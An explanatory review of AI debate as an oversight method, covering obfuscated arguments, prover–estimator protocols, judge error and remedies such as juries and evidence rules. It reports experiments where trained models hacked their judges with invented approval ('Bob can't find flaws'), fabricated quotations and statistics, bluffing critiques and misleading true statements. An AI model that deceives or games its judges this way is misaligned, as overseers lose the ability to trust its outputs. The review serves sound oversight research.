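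Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments. In the largest disagreement about a final claim, one debater was roughly 100% confident in it and the other was 96% confident. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favor the honest side, which is probably too much to ask of them.

Alice could instead object to the argument's structure by saying that no engineer would work out a load limit this way. But if her suspicion comes from having seen many similar problems, she may not be able to justify it to the judge.

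Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so some of these arguments may be easier to refute than they thought. They were also less sure how much the tactic adds in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can be vague or change the subject.

Making debaters write out every step for a checker to go through can fail as a remedy. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, reasoning that is short in a form an AI can judge may need far more steps in a form a person can judge, possibly too many for the AI to write down.

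### Winning without finding the error

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose rules under which Alice wouldn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way until they reach something a person can judge directly.

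The prover's reward grows with the error in the estimate, but only if the prover correctly names the error's direction. In the last round, the error is the gap between the estimate and the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the gap between the estimate and what the estimator's answers about the smaller claims imply, so an estimator who changes position along the way is penalized.

Suppose Bob, the prover, divides his calculation into ten parts, and neither debater knows which one contains the error. Alice gives each part a 90% chance of being right. Whichever part Bob picks is probably right, so her estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If he divides that part into ten more, she can give each a 99% chance and be off by one point. Bob gains almost nothing, because he knows no better than Alice where the error is. Alice wins without exposing the error because her probabilities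 are well calibrated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, an estimator can produce estimates that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not enormously more if each round has only a few parts.

These rules are weak when the prover is honest. Suppose Alice defends the figure of 30 tonnes with 200 correct steps, and Bob, the estimator, says that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 0.5% chance of being the wrong one. Each estimate is nearly right, so Alice gains little by disputing any of them, but together they imply that her argument fails.

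An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds despite small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. A chain of 200 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 200, while an argument from many separate pieces of evidence can have a much smaller ρ.

Suppose engineers have tested 90 bridges of the same design, and the judge will accept whatever most of the tests show. Bob says most of the bridges held 40 tonnes, when in fact at most 45 did. The table shows how easily Alice could catch him by having the judge check random parts of his argument.

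| Bob's argument | Fewest false parts it must contain | Chance that one check finds a false part | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, all of which must be right | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 190 |
| 46 of the 90 tests support 40 tonnes | 1 of 46 | 2.2% | 44 |
| 60 of the 90 tests support 40 tonnes | 15 of 60 | 25% | 10 |

If Bob claims 60 supporting tests, he has to lie about at least 15 of them, and ρ is 4. If he claims 46, he needs to lie about only one.

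A later protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, uses this contrast directly. If the opponent shows that an argument depends too much on single parts, the debater who made it loses at once, as Bob would with his 46 tests. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, with odds calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves on to that part. The protocol's guarantee holds for each question, provided the debaters repeat the debate often enough, whereas the prover–estimator rules work on average over many questions.

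The same work proves that if an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of ρ, finding a false claim takes on the order of ρᵈ human judgments. With three levels, that is about 64 when ρ is 4 and 8 million when ρ is 200. No other protocol that uses human judges only by asking them questions can do substantially better. So for fragile arguments, better rules alone won't let an opponent expose a hidden error using few human judgments.

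Both protocols reject fragile arguments, even correct ones. This is safe, but it excludes mathematical proofs and many engineering calculations, because every step in them must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, and keep debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

Their guarantee also requires an honest prover to know the correct answer to every part of the argument, and training to bring both debaters close to their best strategies. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

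In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried without success to train small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) under these rules, using reading questions. The 1B estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. A sample debate from the 3B model contained subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. That may be right, but models that can't divide a claim sensibly are a poor test of that explanation. They also didn't test any obfuscated arguments.

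### What the judge still has to get right

Someone has to judge the last claim, however the debaters divide an argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) examine what this requires. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and theirs relies on prover–estimator debate. In its summary, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists "good human input" as a key assumption, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and evidence that models aren't avoiding winning strategies during training.

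Buhl and colleagues worry about systematic mistakes by judges, such as those caused by "claims playing on human biases or emotions". A developer would have to show that human judges make few such mistakes, and that a model trained to imitate the judges adds few more. Trial debates on questions with known answers could provide some evidence, but judges who do well in mathematics may do worse on other subjects. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how low the error rate would have to be.

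They expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research, the setting their safety case covers, but they expect other reasoning errors to remain. They still consider good human judgment one of the hardest requirements to meet.

The bridge example shows why the prover–estimator rules don't remove the problem. Bob writes the smaller claims and chooses which one to pursue, so he could steer the debate toward the final claim on which the judge's sympathy matters most, whether the village's need justifies a smaller safety margin. Careful estimates wouldn't protect Alice, because her score depends on how well they match the judge's answer.

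Bob could also change a word's meaning between claims. In one claim, "safe" might mean that a single truck can cross at walking pace, and in another that trucks can cross every day. Both claims could be true, and a judge who sees only one wouldn't notice the switch. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that prover–estimator debate has no defense against this.

Barnes and Christiano had already found a way, called cross-examination, to expose a debater who changes what a word means during a debate. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. If Bob uses the word "safe", Alice can ask his saved copy what it means, and the copy has to answer without knowing which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. If its answer conflicts with what Bob says later, Alice can quote both to the judge.

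### True statements that mislead

Bob can mislead the judge without saying anything false. He might point out that a 38-tonne crane crossed the bridge in 1998 and that the bridge is still standing, but leave out that inspectors found cracks in two beams the next day. If Alice has the inspection report, her best reply is to quote it. This should succeed, just as debaters in the reading experiments could supply a passage that a consultant would have held back. If she doesn't know about the cracks, she can only give the much weaker answer that one crossing doesn't prove the bridge safe for regular traffic.

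The format can also prevent a good reply. Barnes and Christiano had debaters dispute one of the opponent's claims at a time. A dishonest debater could then make several true claims that together suggested something false, and the honest debater had no false claim to dispute. They solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims support, so the honest debater could dispute the implication.

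In these cases the dishonest debater is trying to get a false verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study what debaters can convey when the verdict is correct. In their example, which also involves a bridge, a debater correctly shows that the bridge is unsafe but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge only has to decide whether the bridge is safe, so many sets of true statements would win, and the debater can pick one that also suggests neglect. An opponent who wants to win has little reason to dispute that suggestion, because the verdict doesn't depend on it.

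Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that looks wrong. The reporting debater knows a hidden fact with two possible values, and shifts every report slightly up for one value and slightly down for the other. Small enough shifts hardly affect who wins. But the information they carry grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the shift, until the reports reveal a large part of what there is to know about the hidden fact.

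As a partial remedy, the opponent can challenge the average error over several rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can reveal a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. The check makes more work for the judge and catches only shifts that stay in the same direction.

This result concerns side effects, so it isn't evidence that debate produces false verdicts. It is a mathematical result about an abstract computation, not an experiment with people or language models. It measures what a judge could learn from the reports, not what the judge ends up believing. If something similar happens in ordinary debates, a judge could correctly answer "30 tonnes" and still blame a maintenance crew that nobody in the debate had any reason to defend.

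## Whether training teaches debaters to use these appeals

The debaters in the detective-story experiment used jargon and padding because the experimenters told them to. Debaters trained only to win might learn these techniques without being told, since training reinforces whatever raises the judge's score. They might instead learn that real evidence works better.

### Two experiments from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied training without an opponent. They trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages, using rewards from a second model that imitated human ratings. Then 35 people judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Training barely changed the model's accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. In a similar experiment with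 computer programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, keep its arguments consistent, and make mistakes about cause and effect that were hard to spot. In one answer, it supported a claim about open-access journals with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. The evaluator commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem was mainly due to the reward.

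*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports an experiment in which copies of Llama 3 8B were trained by debating each other about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts, and its confidence in a debater's answer was the reward. After the debaters' training, the judge was right about four percentage points more often. Similar training for consultants did not produce this gain. The result agrees with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts.

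The training also seems to have made the arguments stronger and more informative. But in one published debate between trained copies, both debaters open their rebuttals by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, which either side can do with almost any quotation. A single transcript doesn't show how common this was.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

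They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. A hypothetical judge that accepts 80 of 100 correct solutions and 40 of 100 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.41. If an appeal makes the judge more lenient, so that it accepts 90 correct solutions and 57 wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.37, although d′ hardly changes. A falling MCC can therefore mean that the judge has become worse at distinguishing correct solutions from wrong ones, or only that it has become more lenient or more strict.

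When the model wrote solutions with no critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, as did the judge's MCC. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Avoiding the decline matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

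Slower training may explain part of this stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses. It still reached higher accuracy than the solver without a critic, which suggests slow training isn't the whole explanation.

### Invented approval

The solver without a critic learned to add comments to its solutions that read as if the judge or a critic had already approved the work. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts, and sometimes wrote that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

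In one of the problems, a boss places nine letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, in numerical order, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunchtime the secretary mentions having typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver reasoned that each of the first seven letters may or may not be left, and that letter 9 is always typed next, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. For each set of k letters left from the first seven, there are k + 2 possible orders, so the correct total is 704.

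Much of the solution is invented endorsement. It includes the line "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts) and a prediction of an "Easy win". The judge repeated the argument, called it sound, and accepted the answer.

These endorsements are appeals to credibility that the solver was not instructed to make, though its prompt included a warning that it had to convince a judge and that a critic would look for errors. Aristotle would probably have called them false witnesses. They also resemble the claims of earlier approval that led other model judges to score wrong solutions higher.

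The solver that faced a real critic didn't develop this habit, presumably because an invented comment from the critic helps little when the judge can read what the critic actually wrote.

### What the critic learned

The critic receives the share of the votes that the solver loses, so it gains from every rejection, even when the solution is correct. Once three quarters of the solutions are correct, the critic argues for the false side in three quarters of the debates.

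The critic learned two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped or failed to justify, and it quibbled over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether its numbers should be real or complex. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the votes. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it seldom did. Kenton and colleagues had told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, yet it came to behave just like a critic they had told to attack.

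In one debate, the solver correctly found the two values of x that make three expressions a geometric sequence. The critic claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error" in how the solution handled a first term of zero. The judge redid the algebra and dismissed the objection. A judge that treated the critic's statement as testimony, as one did in the untrained debates Elasky and colleagues studied, would probably have accepted the objection.

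The good results depended on keeping the critic brief. The researchers penalized critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic began winning on almost every problem because the judge favored length. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They think judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. A drawback of the limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

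Even brief critiques contained what the post calls silly attempts to convince the judge, such as bold type, capital letters and a demand for rejection because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. Yet the judge was more reliable and the solver more accurate with this extra turn than without it, so the debaters' tone was a poor guide to the quality of the verdicts.

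Learning to convince the judge of the truth was harder. In a separate experiment, a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict.

The researchers are not very concerned with how the critic behaves, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare an ideal critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But one model plays both roles, so a developer releases the same model that learned to bluff. Its solutions still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, though they didn't contain invented approval. The experiments covered only mathematics.

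### A critic that overwhelmed the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the solver's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The debaters in that experiment were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. Over time, the critic began condemning every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a version with four turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

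Accuracy could still rise because the training compared several attempts at the same problem. If harsh criticism lowers every attempt's score but the better attempts still score slightly higher, the solver keeps learning from the difference. A critic that only raises the judge's criterion, c, doesn't change how the attempts rank.

Kenton and colleagues point to several differences in set-up. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, which came from an easier collection, and the judging was already accurate. They think this is why the other team handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text, often single words). Kenton and colleagues' own experiment used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all the models' parameters.

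The length of the critiques may matter as much as any of these differences. A critic in the Qwen experiment could write several hundred words per turn, and the Gemini critic also dominated when its length was not limited. The main Qwen results also come from a single run of each protocol, so some of the contrast could be due to chance.

### How far a judge can be fooled

Hacking might depend on the judge's ability, or on how that ability compares with that of the model in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by training small models on grade-school mathematics, with no opponent. The experiment used 12 pairings of models (0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters) and judges (0.6 to 8 billion). The judge saw a problem and a solution and answered yes or no.

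Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance rates, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

Wang measured the depth of the hacking by how much of the remaining room for error the model had used up:

h = (false acceptance rate − initial false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − initial false acceptance rate)

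In the same pairing, the judge accepted 26.5% of the wrong answers on training problems at the start and about 86% late in training, so h was about 0.81. Across the pairings, h was lower for judges that had been better before training at scoring correct answers above wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

It is less clear whether a judge's lead over its model delays hacking. In both comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead was hacked sooner, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its lead. Only one judge was smaller than its model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the weak judges for which debate is meant.

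The answers that fooled these judges were fluent solutions with errors in them. In one, the model added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41, and a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer. Similar errors were about as common under strong judges as under weak ones.

### Sorting what the models learned

| What the model learned | Experiment | Closest appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Longer critiques | Kenton and colleagues, no word limit | Apparent logos |
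| Quibbles, false objections and invented quotations | Kenton and colleagues, critic | Apparent logos |
| Bold type, capitals and accusations | Kenton and colleagues, both roles | Pathos, in a crude form |
| Invented approval and authoritative language | Kenton and colleagues, solver without a critic | Ethos |
| Harsh condemnation of every solution | Qwen experiment, critic | Apparent logos with some pathos |
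| Fluent solutions with a wrong step | Wang | Apparent logos |
| Invented statistics and quotations | Wen and colleagues | Apparent logos with some ethos |

Most of these are apparent logos. A long critique seems to contain many objections, and a spurious objection has the same form as a real one. The harsh condemnations resemble the indignant language that Aristotle listed among the apparent enthymemes.

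Training has therefore led models to use some emotional language and some appeals to credibility without being told to. None of these researchers reports a model that learned to tell a sad story, frighten the judge about consequences, or describe its own qualifications.

### Why mathematics may hide other appeals

A problem about a secretary's letters involves no one for a judge to pity. Training also reinforces only what a model sometimes tries, and models seldom tell sad stories when doing algebra. Debaters trained to argue about whether to evacuate a town below a damaged dam would have much more material for emotional appeals.

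Which appeals debaters learn to use may also depend on the judge. Appeals to pity did little to sway model judges in earlier tests, so training with a model judge may seldom reward them. The Gemini judge also had an instruction to ignore persuasive language, which didn't prevent the hacking but may have made some other appeals less rewarding. A human judge might reward different appeals. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, but only to test the finished models, on questions about passages and programs.

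Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjects with no clear right answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. They also found that when they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, debaters may learn stock appeals that fit any case, like those Gorgias taught, more easily than arguments that fit only one.

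To find out, an experimenter would need to train debaters on questions where people stand to lose something, and count how often the true and false sides each use each kind of appeal as training goes on. If the false side came to use an appeal much more often than the true side, the appeal's effects on the judge would no longer cancel out.

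## Rules and judging arrangements that limit the effect

If training taught dishonest debaters to use a rhetorical appeal more often than honest debaters do, developers could ban the appeal, prepare judges to resist it, or change the procedure so that less depends on the judge's impression. Courts have the most experience with such bans.

### Excluding an appeal

The Areopagus in Athens made litigants keep to the facts of the case. American federal courts are more permissive. *Rule 403* of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court exclude relevant evidence only if dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value as proof. The rule's drafters defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. Hurting one side's case is not enough to make evidence unfairly prejudicial. The UNC School of Government's *Prejudice,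 Confusion, Waste of Time* points out, in explaining North Carolina's version of the rule, that anything that tends to show guilt is prejudicial to the defense.

In the bridge debate, this test would exclude the story of the woman who burned her chairs to keep warm, because her hardship is not evidence of how much weight the steel can bear. It would also exclude Bob's claim to have studied 2,000 bridges, since Alice has studied them too. If the question were whether to evacuate a town below a damaged dam, the test would keep the danger to the residents because it is directly relevant to the decision, whereas a flat ban on emotional appeals would remove it.

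Rule 403 also covers evidence that confuses the issues or misleads the jury. But to exclude Bob's 200-step calculation on those grounds, whoever applied the rule would have to know that it was wrong, or else exclude Alice's correct calculation as well.

In a jury trial, the judge can keep evidence from the jurors. A debate would similarly need a separate person or model to filter arguments, because a judge would have to read a sad story to decide whether to exclude it. Debaters could then try to exploit that filter as well as the judge. They might learn to disguise their appeals, as Irving and Askell feared they would with racist arguments.

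The drafters also advised courts to consider whether a party could prove the same point in another way. Jessica Salerno's black-and-white photographs of wounds gave jurors nearly the same information as the color versions and led to fewer convictions. Similarly, a third model could restate each debate turn in plain language before the judge reads it. This would remove jargon, capital letters and indignation, but it might also make a terrible situation sound ordinary. It would do little about plausible errors, since plain justifications misled the JUPE judges about as much as persuasive ones.

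A court can instead admit the evidence and instruct jurors to use it only for a proper purpose. Pace University's *Emotional Influence in the Courtroom* calls such instructions ineffective, and warnings about persuasion barely helped most of the AI judges described earlier.

None of the debate experiments tested a relevance rule of this kind. The closest was Khan and colleagues' version in which debaters could only quote from the story, and their model judges were most accurate under it. That rule excludes nearly every rhetorical appeal, but it requires a trusted text that contains the answer. Word limits are a cruder rule because they cut good explanations as well as padding.

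### Making the judge slow down

In a debate that allows rhetorical appeals, the judge has to resist them. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) studied how trial judges make decisions, partly by giving them the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

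Guthrie and colleagues concluded that judges, like other people, mostly decide by intuition and sometimes correct themselves by deliberating. Emotion tends to work through intuition, so anything that makes a judge stop and think should weaken emotion's influence. They propose giving judges more time, written opinions, training with feedback, and scripts or checklists.

A checklist for a debate judge might include two questions about each reason for the verdict. Could the debater have said the same thing if the coin toss had assigned them the other answer? How did the judge check the claim? A judge relying on Bob's 2,000 bridges would have to answer yes to the first question and leave the second blank.

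Guthrie and colleagues' experiments show how judges decide, but they don't show that a checklist would improve verdicts in an AI debate. People may use a checklist to write down reasons for a choice they have already made. The legal realists, whom Guthrie and colleagues discuss, believed judges do this. Citing physical evidence didn't stop presentation from swaying judges in the detective debates, and reasoning step by step tended to make one of Hwang and colleagues' model judges easier to sway. Checklists also take up limited judging time.

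It would take less work to discard the verdicts that judges are unsure about. When Carro and colleagues kept only human verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the cutoff to 85 brought accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. In the detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. If an appeal makes judges both wrong and more confident, this filter will keep their wrong verdicts.

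### Three judges instead of one

Another option is to use several judges who don't all make the same mistakes. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer an argument toward a judge's blind spots, and proposes juries of people as a partial remedy. Voudouris expects juries to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

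Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the panel is right 64.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the panel is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Most real panels fall somewhere in between. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, to predict how correlated votes affect a jury's accuracy. In this example, a correlation of 0.25 lowers accuracy to 62.2% and one of 0.5 lowers it to 60.8%, which removes most of the benefit.

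A panel can also be worse than a single judge. Suppose the 60% is an average over two kinds of debate. In two thirds of the debates, neither side makes a certain appeal, and each judge is right 80% of the time. In the other third, the dishonest debater makes the appeal, and each judge is right 20% of the time. The judges err independently within each kind of debate.

| Invented debates | One judge is right | Majority of three is right |
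|---|---|---|
| Without the appeal | 80% | 89.6% |
| With the appeal | 20% | 10.4% |
| All debates | 60% | 63.2% |

The panel is more accurate overall, but the appeal wins about 90% of the time with the panel, compared with 80% with a single judge. Training on the panel's verdicts would therefore reward the appeal more reliably than training on one judge's. If dishonest debaters came to use it every time, the panel's accuracy would fall to 10.4%.

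### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges on their debates about scientific and technological developments. They took the answers of 216 people who had judged individually, sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes.

When the groups decided by simple majority, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant, but they measure the debate's effect on a group, not the advantage of a group over one person.

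The published figures allow a rough comparison with individuals. The judges came from three experiments in which 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 62.8% by majority vote, almost exactly the groups' result. The match is encouraging, but with 72 groups, their measured accuracy could easily be off by ten points. Weighting by confidence improved the result in only two more groups.

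Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person exchanged short messages with two language models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

### Panels of models

Voting by models brought no significant gain. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it with majority voting, and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three.

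The design made success difficult because the researchers instructed some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the others to hold a false one, and in half the panels the false belief had a majority of one. These panels therefore show that voting preserves a bias most judges share, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes. The researchers didn't test panels of different models.

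During discussion among seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. When three identical judges had to reach a consensus through discussion, accuracy fell significantly, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Identical judges tended to follow the majority. In panels of three identical judges that didn't have to reach a consensus, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels of three, lone judges abandoned right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong answers 25.8% of the time. The judges in mixed panels were also assigned different personalities and backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

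Other experiments suggest that it is hard to get model judges to make independent errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that accuracy on one benchmark was 46.3% with one vote from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing model families under the same prompt did not by itself make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that established methods of combining votes, even with access to the right answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panels and independent voters.

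Some judges also tend to err in the same direction. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made about 60% to 65% of their mistakes by accepting a wrong answer. An appeal that makes judges more lenient would probably lead a panel of such judges to accept even more wrong answers.

### Replacing the contest with a joint search

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, remove the two advocates that a panel would still have to decide between. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and a weaker model reads the exchange and decides. Neither model gains by winning, which removes the incentive to flatter or frighten the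 judge.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the judges' accuracy, averaged over three benchmarks, and the accuracy of the better model's first answers.

| Pair of models | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better model alone |
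|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Debate was a weak baseline here, since a coin toss between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. Disagreement resolution also beat double consultancy by 5.1 points, but that lead came entirely from one pair of models. On average, a developer who simply trusted the better model would have done slightly better than one who used disagreement resolution.

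The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rarely had to choose between competing answers because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases. When they agreed, it accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Since the final accuracy was 62.1%, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer in roughly a third of cases. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

The procedure therefore shifts the problem of persuasion from the judge to the models, which can also give in to a bad argument. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its recorded moves, and over 40% of those changes were from right to wrong.

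Jiang and colleagues assume that both models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would cause similar problems for debate and for their procedure. This is a large assumption for a method of supervising models that may not be honest. They also didn't train any models this way, so it is unknown whether rewarding two models based on the judge's verdict would teach them to agree on whatever the judge likes. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the procedure helped the weakest judges most, while stronger judges did better with debate.

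### Accepting only what the judge can check

A stricter procedure would give the judge's impressions no weight. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person runs checks on a model's claim, accepts it only after it passes enough of them, and rejects it if it fails any. The story of the cold village would not count, because it isn't the result of a check.

Each extra check makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but also makes a true one more likely to be rejected by mistake. If 15 of Bob's 60 bridge tests don't support the 40-tonne claim and the judge looks up ten of the 60 at random, Bob has about a 4% chance of going undetected. But if the judge misreads one record in 20, an honest debater with 60 genuine tests has only a 60% chance of passing all ten checks. With one misreading in 100, that chance is 90%.

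The method also requires a known limit on how often a check will pass a false claim. Choosing records at random provides that limit if the records are reliable. There may be no such limit for judgments about whether a policy is fair or a risk is worth taking.

### Planning for the judge's mistakes

Developers could choose between these arrangements more easily if they knew what kind of mistakes their judges make. One proposal is to treat each smaller claim in a debate as a separate trial. Judges would rate how likely each claim is to be true and how confident they are, and then choose a winner. A developer could use claims with known answers to estimate how well each judge tells true claims from false ones (discriminability, d′) and how readily the judge accepts a claim as true (criterion, c), with and without a rhetorical appeal.

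If an appeal only lowers c, requiring stronger evidence could correct that. If it lowers d′, a stricter standard would only make the judge reject more claims, true and false alike. A related measure, meta-d′, shows how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. A low meta-d′ would be a reason not to discard uncertain verdicts or weight votes by confidence.

The proposal also includes a model, trained on results from psychology experiments, that would flag claims likely to exploit a human bias. The system would hide those claims or show them with a warning. No one knows whether a model can do this in long debates, and each false alarm could hide an honest debater's good argument or attach a warning to it. The measurements come from questions with known answers and may not apply to the harder questions debate is meant for.

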